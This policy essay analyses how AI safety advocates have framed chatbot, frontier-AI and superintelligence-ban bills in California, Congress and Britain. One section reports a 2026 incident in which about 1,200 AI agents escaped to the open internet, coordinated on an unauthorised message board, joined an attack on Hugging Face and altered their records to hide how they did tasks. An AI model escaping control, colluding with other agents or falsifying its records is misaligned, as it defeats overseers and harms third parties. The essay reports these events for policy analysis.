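Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 243 and cited Setzer's death as the reason for it. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

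An operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to Californians, must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could think it was. The operator must also publish a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing material about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who mention either one to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

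All seven sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and the final votes were 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla described both votes as bipartisan. But only four of the Assembly's 20 Republicans voted for the bill, while one voted against it and 15 recorded no vote, according to the roll call in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Not voting lets a legislator avoid both regulating an industry and opposing a bill about children's deaths. In California, the harm-first pitch seems to have kept more Republicans from opposing the bill than it persuaded to support it.

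The July version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties, with a public summary of the results. It would also have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, and made them report how often their chatbots brought up suicide unprompted. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies objected that the reports and audits would cost the makers of general-purpose AI a lot and do little for users. The Assembly privacy committee's staff replied that audits ensured companies "aren't grading their own homework". By September, the Assembly had removed all three provisions.

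Setzer's death helped pass a bill about suicidal teenagers, but the bill lost its independent audit requirement after industry fought it. Industry objected to what the bill required of companies, and probably would have done so even if Padilla had opened with something other than Setzer's death. The loss matters to people who worry about catastrophe because they often want independent audits of the most powerful models.

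### The federal GUARD Act

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and three other senators. At the press conference, Hawley said Congress had "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Seven more senators had joined by December (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). By May 2026 the bill had 20 sponsors, 13 Democrats and 7 Republicans, including senators as far apart politically as Tom Cotton and Peter Welch. This mix of sponsors is much better evidence of cross-party support than the vote in California.

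The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Medill, the Northwestern University journalism school, reported the vote as 22 to 0. Some civil liberties and privacy groups thought the bill's language was too broad, according to The Record (*Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already argued against SB 243 on free-speech grounds.

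The bill's last recorded action was on 11 May 2026, when the committee sent it to the full Senate to await a floor vote. A companion bill is before the House. Other federal bills on children's safety have also won large majorities without becoming law. The House "overwhelmingly approved" a package of them in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate panel unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal first introduced in 2022. The two chambers still had to settle their differences, Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

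States have been more active, with nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, regards many of the bills as products of moral panic and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to bans and age checks. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are helping to draft legislation and trying to exempt some of their key products. The article features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and killed herself within a year.

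### Reading the GUARD Act for loss of control

An advocate who fears extinction could support the GUARD Act just because it protects children. Finding out whether it would also reduce the chance of losing control of a superintelligence requires reading it clause by clause. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original bill and the committee's replacement, which the table uses. "Frontier training" means training the most capable models.

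| Clause | What it does | Bearing on loss of control or frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offences (section 4) | Fines of up to $250,000 for releasing a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual content or pushes them towards suicide, self-injury, violence or homicide | Slight: a company has a reason to study how its model behaves, but only towards minors |
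| Accounts and age checks (5a, 5b) | Users of AI companions need an account and must prove they are adults | None |
| Disclosure (5c) | Every chatbot must state at the start of a conversation that it is AI, must not deceive users who ask whether it is human, and must not pose as a doctor, lawyer or other professional | Slight: researchers who fear loss of control worry about deception, but this covers only a few false claims |
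| Ban for minors (6) | Companies must keep minors off AI companions | None |
| Penalties (7a, 7c, 7d) | The US Attorney General can seek up to $250,000 for each violation of sections 5 and 6; state attorneys general can seek court orders | None beyond the duties they enforce |
| Limit on new rules (7b) | The Attorney General may not make rules about AI development, deployment or operation outside the Act's scope | Negative: it blocks one route to wider rules |
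| State laws (7e) | State laws that protect chatbot users at least as well remain in force | None: it doesn't mention state laws on frontier models |

Most of the duties fall on a company that makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". They would not apply to a system far more capable than any human that a company trained and used only inside its own data centre to design the next system. That is close to the situation extinction-first advocates fear most.

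The original bill would have gone a little further by making it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot with the forbidden tendencies, so prosecutors could perhaps have acted before a release. The committee deleted "design" and "develop". It also removed a clause letting the Attorney General issue subpoenas for investigations under the Act, and replaced a general power to make regulations with the limited one in the table. These changes moved the bill further away from the development of AI, but the committee also made it harsher towards companies that harm children by raising the maximum fines from $100,000 to $250,000.

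SB 243's duties also start when a chatbot interacts with a user, and they mostly concern suicide, sex and chatbots passing as human. A company that learns to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm learns something about controlling models, so some of the methods may carry over. But it could comply fully with both bills and still not know how to control a superintelligence.

### Which AI safety groups took part

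The public record of SB 243 gives little sign that AI safety organisations helped to write the bill. The longest list of supporters, in the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has eight names, including associations of paediatricians and psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for AI legislation. Four organisations that one might expect to find are missing from this list and from those in the other two analyses: Encode, a student-founded AI policy group; Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington; the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter; and Humans First, a political advocacy group that wants to bring the wider public into AI politics.

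These lists are incomplete. By September 2025 the Senate's list of supporters had shrunk to three and no longer included Common Sense Media, the Transparency Coalition or the paediatricians, who had praised the curb on addictive rewards. Yet the Transparency Coalition publicly thanked Padilla when the bill passed. An organisation could evidently support SB 243 without being listed, so the four groups may have helped in ways the lists don't record.

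It is even less clear whether any of the four groups worked on the GUARD Act, or what they told senators if they did. Hawley's office quoted RAINN, an organisation that fights sexual violence, and said that other, unnamed advocates and organisations were present. Blumenthal credited parents. Neither senator's announcements name any of the four groups, but press releases are not reliable evidence of who has been lobbying.

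In the letters that the California committees quoted, supporters wrote only about children and mental health. Common Sense Media objected to treating children as "experimental subjects". The Transparency Coalition wrote that young people form strong bonds with chatbots because their brains are still developing. It also wrote that chatbots had led to "a teen trying to kill his parents", apparently a reference to the Texas case. In the committee's account of that case, the chatbot hinted at such a killing, but the committee does not mention the boy attempting one. Advocates can exaggerate concrete harms too, although legislative staff can check this sort of claim quickly.

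This limits what the two bills can show about tactics. Lawmakers responded to parents talking about their own children. They might respond differently to an adviser who tells the same story but is mainly worried about something else, particularly if they suspect a hidden motive.

### The gateway argument

Some advocates who fear extinction still want to work on child safety because they expect it to lead further. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that harms to children, lost jobs and surveillance are what people are "feeling right now", and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. McCoy describes these harms as symptoms, and the disease as a small group of investors and executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. McCoy thinks people who fear superintelligence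 are fighting the same disease.

A pro-industry network of political funds has reported raising more than $75 million, and McCoy doubts that AI safety can ever match the industry's money unless it allies itself with groups that have their own power. John Sherman, who approaches the same goal indirectly, wants advocates to "run full speed ahead towards people who are concerned about their kids" and to recruit ordinary people who will talk about AI in their own communities. The argument is that once these people are organised, they can demand laws, and that laws written to protect children can later be broadened. A parent who learns that a company can't stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also wonder how the company would control a much more powerful system.

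The American bills support part of this. Harm to children does get lawmakers to act, across party lines in the Senate, but the bills don't show that it works by bringing in voters. In his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalls a vigil outside the Capitol the week before the committee vote, attended by "tens of parents". The San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 was at least as large, drawing between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people by Transformer's account. The parents had lost children and wanted senators to pass an existing bill, while the protesters wanted rival chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. Who was speaking and what they asked for probably mattered more than the size of the crowd.

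Blumenthal also moved from general AI safety to child safety, the opposite of the path McCoy and Sherman describe. He told the committee that he and Hawley began working on AI in 2023 with a general framework for safety and for reviewing what AI can do. The GUARD Act came out of that work and the parents' testimony. The committee approved the bill unanimously, which may give the two senators a reason to write more bills about children.

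California legislators took up a second bill, SB 300, to tighten SB 243. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would change when the duties towards minors apply and strengthen the duty to prevent sexual material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this duty would no longer be limited to images. The same trade groups opposed SB 300. Laws do expand, as the gateway argument predicts, but so far the expansion of SB 243 has stayed within child safety.

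### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

Britain provides a longer test. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017. In 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death, along with depression. By then public debate had shifted from the posts she had seen to the algorithms that delivered them, so people were discussing a company's design decisions rather than a family's misfortune. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

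Parliament left room for the Act to grow. Ofcom writes the detailed codes that companies follow, and ministers can add to the list of priority offences, the crimes that platforms must actively work to prevent, without passing a new Act. That is how the law came to cover more kinds of intimate-image abuse. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and Reform UK attacks it as censorship, but the government refused to repeal it and has continued to add to it. An advocate could reasonably hope that a public that defends one technology regulator will later defend another.

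The Act still regulates only services that people use, so Parliament would need a different law to regulate a model that a company trains and runs privately. British campaigners seem to have reached the same conclusion, since Sobel and Clement-Jones tried to add their shutdown power to a bill on cyber security.

The Act was also slow. It became law nearly six years after Molly Russell's death, and three years later it still doesn't cover frontier training. An advocate who thinks superintelligence is decades away has time to wait for a child safety law to broaden. But that wait is too long for one who takes seriously the estimate, repeated by the British government itself, that AI could exceed human abilities by 2030.

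The GUARD Act would leave even less room for expansion. The Attorney General could issue regulations to carry out its duties, much as Ofcom writes codes, but the committee's amendment forbids any requirement that the Act doesn't expressly authorise. Congress would need a new bill to extend the law to frontier models.

### Leicht's objection and the replies

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes the whole strategy. He expects that if AI safety becomes a movement for everyone's grievances, it will end up dropping extinction, the one concern he thinks should be central. He also thinks that demands with popular appeal, including child safety legislation, don't necessarily make good policy. And he is wary of taking extinction to the "lowest common denominator" without confidence that non-experts know enough to contribute productively. "I think people are just not that good at it," he told Transformer,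 though he admitted he had no solution to the gap between AI insiders and everyone else.

Leicht expects coalition members to bargain away provisions on catastrophic risk in order to keep more popular ones. The GUARD Act looks like the outcome he fears, since senators approved it unanimously and it contains nothing on catastrophic risk except a clause that prevents the Attorney General from addressing it. But the bill never had catastrophic risk provisions to give up, so it is much weaker evidence for him than a bill that began with both those and child safety provisions and ended with only child safety.

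If AI safety advocates help make chatbot laws popular, that may not build support for the laws they care about most. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It called for federal legislation to replace them, but said that this legislation should leave state child safety laws alone. Politicians can therefore protect child safety laws while overriding state rules on frontier models.

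McCoy replies that Leicht's position is "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" common among AI safety people. McCoy argues that Congress will pass AI laws regardless and that organised groups will decide what is in them, so if the AI safety community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Transformer adds that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, which suggests that advocates would give up little by joining a coalition.

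This reply is persuasive about the need to take part, but it only works if advocates stay involved until legislators settle the wording. California's audit requirement was a good opportunity to do so. In the summer of 2025, a popular bill included a requirement that AI companies let outsiders check their work. Trade groups were attacking it, and none of the four AI safety groups was on the committees' lists of supporters. Parents make the case for child safety better than AI safety advocates do, so an advocate who joins their campaign might do more good by fighting for a clause like that than by repeating the parents' arguments.

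Leicht's fear that child safety will crowd out catastrophic risk also has a counterexample. In September 2025, California's legislature passed both SB 243, the chatbot bill, and SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The chatbot bill did not lead to SB 53, which grew out of SB 1047, a stronger bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier and whose supporters had talked about catastrophe from the start.

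## California's SB 1047, a catastrophe bill that did not speak of extinction

SB 1047 fell between extinction warnings and concrete harms. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 to keep the most powerful AI models from causing disasters, such as a new pathogen or a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid. The bill's text never mentions extinction, but one of its three co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement eight months before the bill was introduced. The other co-sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group, and Economic Security California Action, which worried about a few companies controlling the computing power that AI needs.

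### What the bill would have required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of those models. Wiener told legislators that no model had yet reached the threshold.

The bill aimed to prevent what it called "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone make or use. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity.

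Before training such a model, a company would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a redacted safety plan. It would then have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have used or released the model if that risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General and could not have punished employees who reported dangers. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a company 10% of what it had spent on computing power for the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

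Much of this bears on loss of control, though the bill doesn't use the phrase. The clause on crimes committed with little human oversight describes a small-scale version of it. The safety plan had to consider whether someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way, and AI systems that build more capable AI systems are central to the argument that AI could cause extinction. The ban on risky use also applied inside the company, except for training and testing, so SB 1047 would have regulated what a company did in its private data centre, which the GUARD Act and SB 243 do not.

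Earlier drafts were stricter in most respects. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed in April, a company could not even begin training if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to certify its safety findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division. According to Bustamante, Wiener removed the agency and the perjury penalty in August in response to industry advice. The final bill also replaced the ban on risky training with a duty to take reasonable care. The audit requirement, however, became stricter. The April version had asked for audits only "as appropriate", while the final bill required them every year. The Future of Life Institute had urged Wiener to require independent audits.

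The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In August, the Assembly passed a weaker, amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9, with eight more senators opposed than in May.

### Who brought up extinction

Supporters mostly described the danger as a matter of public safety and national security, but some also raised extinction with legislators. The Center for AI Safety quoted its extinction statement in its letter to the Judiciary Committee. The committee's staff quoted it too, and wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". Encode Justice, by contrast, wrote about testing and cybersecurity, and Geoffrey Hinton called the risks "very real" without saying what they were.

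Opponents raised the subject to ridicule it. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The staff replied by citing the extinction statement again.

In August Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and complained that it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Critics had made the same complaint about the extinction statement in 2023, but the bill didn't mention extinction.

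In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. Whatever one thought of existential risks, he wrote, they "are not the focus of this legislation". He had in mind harms that were "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He also listed nine other bills before the legislature that dealt with problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that four days later Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, still objecting to "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks".

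Leaving extinction out of the bill had not protected it from that attack. It also put Wiener in the awkward position of setting aside the danger that one of his co-sponsors was best known for warning about. He may well have meant what he wrote, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still support a bill about pathogens and power grids. But an official who had read both his letter and the Center for AI Safety's could reasonably have wondered which one explained the bill's purpose.

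More careful wording might not have helped, because opponents also attacked provisions the bill didn't contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed false descriptions of who the bill covered, what counted as perjury and when a company had to be able to shut a model down.

Some of the bill's allies had more immediate concerns. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporters' account, describes SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood performers' union, as a major endorser. The union's letter to the governor seemed to be about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter focused more on existential risk. McCoy recommends this kind of alliance, which in this case formed behind a bill about catastrophe.

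### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also opposed applying strict rules to a large model doing something basic, regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules grounded in evidence and pointed to the more than a dozen AI bills he had just signed, which dealt with "specific, known risks".

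Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but he did not mention extinction.

Several of his points had come from the bill's opponents. A coalition of industry associations had told the Judiciary Committee in April that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Lofgren's letter and the veto message both mention the need to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety". The overlap suggests that Newsom had listened to the opponents, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* gave a blunter explanation and called his apparent wish for a broader law "nonsensical", since such a law would have even less chance of passing. If Transformer was right about his motives, advocates can learn little from the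 message about how to word the next bill.

### Soares's case for candour

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) reports that one of the people who helped write SB 1047 concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a little more watering down might have saved it. Soares, a friend of that person, disagreed. While the bill was being written, Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it.

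He begins by claiming that many advocates fear superintelligence above all but warn officials about other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they expect these to sound more reasonable.

He argues that this expectation is often mistaken. Besides the dinners with worried officials, he cites what happened when he and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Soares thinks advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly. He also thinks that advocates who sound ashamed of the idea teach listeners to treat it as shameful.

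In the third step, people compare the danger an advocate describes with what the advocate wants done about it. Soares writes that if AI might kill everyone, it is "fishy" to respond with a bill that requires annual reports.

Finally, Soares argues that politicians who don't hear the real reason for a bill will supply their own. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put "artificial roadblocks" in the way of competition with China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have". To him, these remarks show that politicians saw AI regulation as an attempt by big companies to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that a bill that stated the danger plainly would at least have started a debate about that danger.

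He recalls telling the drafters that his version was less likely to become law but would do more good for the public conversation, though he concedes that hindsight may have colored his memory.

The last two steps fit SB 1047 badly. Soares describes it as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", but it would also have barred companies from releasing dangerous models and required them to be able to shut those models down. Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, and neither had a vote in California's legislature. The opponents who wrote to Sacramento often understood that the bill was connected with existential risk, and Lofgren gave that connection as a reason to reject it. Chamber of Progress mocked fears of runaway machines and warned in the same submission that the bill would entrench the largest companies, so hearing about the danger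 did not stop it from raising competition.

The evidence about officials is also hard to interpret, as Soares partly admits. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem. Several members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public.

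### The replies

One commenter on the essay asked which opponents of SB 1047 would have supported a stricter, franker bill. The commenter argued that the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have, and that a stricter bill would have given them more to attack. Soares answered that he had wanted a differently designed bill and had no firm view on whether it would have passed. His answer does not resolve the objection for anyone whose first aim is to get a law passed.

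Others thought Soares's advice was right for 2025 but not for the years when SB 1047 was being drafted. His friend made this point, as did a commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023. The commenter recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and said that by 2025 entire government offices took the subject seriously. Another commenter credited the change almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive when he met them in the summer of 2023. ControlAI's British signatures can't show who is right, because ControlAI gathered almost all of them after the veto.

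One reply defends modest requests by pointing out that a person who wants to end most carbon emissions can still support subsidies for solar power, and nobody finds this suspicious. Some politicians will never back the radical measure but will vote for the mild one. This seems right to me for most kinds of politics, though modest requests work better when the advocate has also stated the larger aim. Soares says that stating it is perfectly compatible with cooperating on smaller things.

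Candour also leads people with different beliefs to say different things. A commenter who puts the risk at around 25% said that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so it would be dishonest to tell officials simply that the race should stop. Soares advises people to say whatever they really think is the main problem. If everyone did this, lawmakers would hear several different messages from AI safety advocates, some much milder than his.

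The best support for Soares came from a commenter who had tried the alternative during about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The commenter had expected people who joined over other issues to become concerned about extinction later. But when the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. This is one organiser's experience, and PauseAI may just have been bad at reaching artists, but it counts against the gateway argument that McCoy and Sherman make for child safety.

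### What SB 53 adds

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Some supporters had feared after the veto that they would not get another chance. *SB 1047 gets vetoed* predicted that the idea might disappear, because bills that return until they pass usually have a powerful special interest behind them.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the law's main duties, which are lighter than those in SB 1047.

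| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or in some cases at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Release of a new model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed after publishing a report |
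| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", and its examples include a model evading its developer's control, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required audits from 2030. Legislators dropped them, as they did the audits in the chatbot bill SB 243 that same summer. In the Assembly, 59 members voted for SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That is 11 more than voted for SB 1047 and the same number as voted for SB 243, whose supporters told stories of teenagers who had died.

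SB 53 gives some support to the drafter who wanted a milder bill. Wiener asked for less and got a law that still refers to catastrophe and loss of control. But Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size, and SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models and developers. Either he cared less about this once the duties were lighter, or it was never his main reason. Newsom's expert group may have mattered more than the lighter duties, since he could hardly complain that a bill based on its report lacked evidence. AI had also had another year to improve, which may have influenced him too.

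Soares could accept all of this and keep his view. SB 53 makes companies publish and follow their own plans for handling catastrophic risk, but a company that does so can still build a superintelligence. He judges a bill by whether it leads people to understand the danger and respond to it, so he may see a weak law that passes easily as another failure to do so.

The two bills can't settle the disagreement, because neither mentions extinction, as Soares recommends doing. They also impose different duties on companies, so at most they show that Newsom would sign a bill with lighter duties. A test of candour would need a bill with the same duties as SB 1047 and an opening section declaring that AI could kill everyone, put before the same governor at the same time. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later introduced in Congress states the danger openly, but it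 also proposes a ban on superintelligence, so it differs from SB 1047 in both its language and its requirements.

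## Two bills to ban superintelligence, in London and Washington

In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. SB 1047 never attempted such a ban. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the unsuccessful kill switch amendment, presented the British bill on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the American one on 23 September. Politicians from at least four parties backed Sobel's ban, while the American ban began as a project of the Democratic left. The way the sponsors talked about AI may not fully explain this difference, because they also requested different things from legislatures that work differently.

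### The summer's agent incidents

Both bills came after months of news about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The day before Sobel's speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported agents doing things their operators never intended. In each case, people had given an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it alone for hours or days to work out how to do it. Narayan added that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

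The attack on Hugging Face involved many more agents than the single escaped one Ahmed described in July. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents reached the open internet. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They also experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks.

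Incidents like this bring the two pitches closer together. An adviser who opens with a child harmed by a chatbot has to change the subject to get to superintelligence, but one who opens with escaped agents only has to argue that more capable agents would be harder to stop. A lawmaker might still reject that step and conclude from the Hugging Face incident that AI companies need better security.

Sanders and Casar cited the incidents when they announced their bill, and British supporters of regulation used them too. The incidents also make it harder to judge how much either bill's wording affected its support, because lawmakers who backed a ban in September might have refused the same words in May.

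### What Sobel proposed

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a change in the law. Bills introduced this way seldom get any further. Parallel Parliament explains that often only "ballot bills", whose sponsors have won priority for debating time, have a real chance of progressing. Any other backbencher's bill needs to be high on the day's agenda or face no objections. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness.

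ControlAI wrote the bill and published it as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a title Pinsent Masons and MLex also use. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) links to Parliament's page for the bill and calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, so the official title may leave out "Security". Sobel argued for the bill mainly on security grounds.

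ControlAI's draft bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, get around or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention extinction or whether the system is smarter than a person. A court would have to decide whether a system could, for example, defeat the army.

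The draft tries to solve this problem by restricting what it calls precursors, the steps that lead to such a system. Ministers would have to track who uses large amounts of computing power and make rules to prevent significant improvements in four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into dangerous acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. These abilities count as precursors only where the AI can act without meaningful human direction. It would also be a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI without a person approving each important stage.

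Anyone who intentionally developed a superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever was more, and good intentions would not be a defence for individuals or companies.

Sobel's speech stayed close to this security argument. He told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. "Colleagues, we need to take back control," he said, borrowing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He added that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed such a threat. This argument was unusual for a Labour MP, and a Conservative could comfortably repeat it. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel again asked the government to treat superintelligence as a national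 security priority.

ControlAI tells parliamentarians in private briefings that AI could cause extinction, but its bill, like the kill switch amendment, is about national security. Soares might object that this hides the main point. The choice is easier to defend here than it was for SB 1047, because a machine that could defeat the army, the police and the government is most of what people who fear extinction are afraid of. The bill describes that loss of control but doesn't say what would follow.

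### The letter and the government's answer

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" and seek an international agreement. Stan reports that they came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from Labour's left, also signed, as did Arlene Foster and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, who had both spoken in the Lords debate in January.

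This is stronger support than ControlAI's earlier statement received, because a ban goes far beyond what the government had already promised. Sobel said over 125 parliamentarians had backed that statement. If everyone who signed the letter came from this group, a little over half of the group was willing to move from binding regulation to a ban. The proportion may be lower, since some of the signatories could be new. The signatures are also weak evidence of how anyone would vote, because former ministers and peers have no government job to lose and nobody was counting votes.

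The government had already refused to support the bill. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the refusal and said that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Goldsmith then asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied on 28 September, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use, much as ministers had told the Lords in January. He didn't use the word "superintelligent". Narayan (2026) had been a little more open in a letter to a Commons committee five days earlier, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

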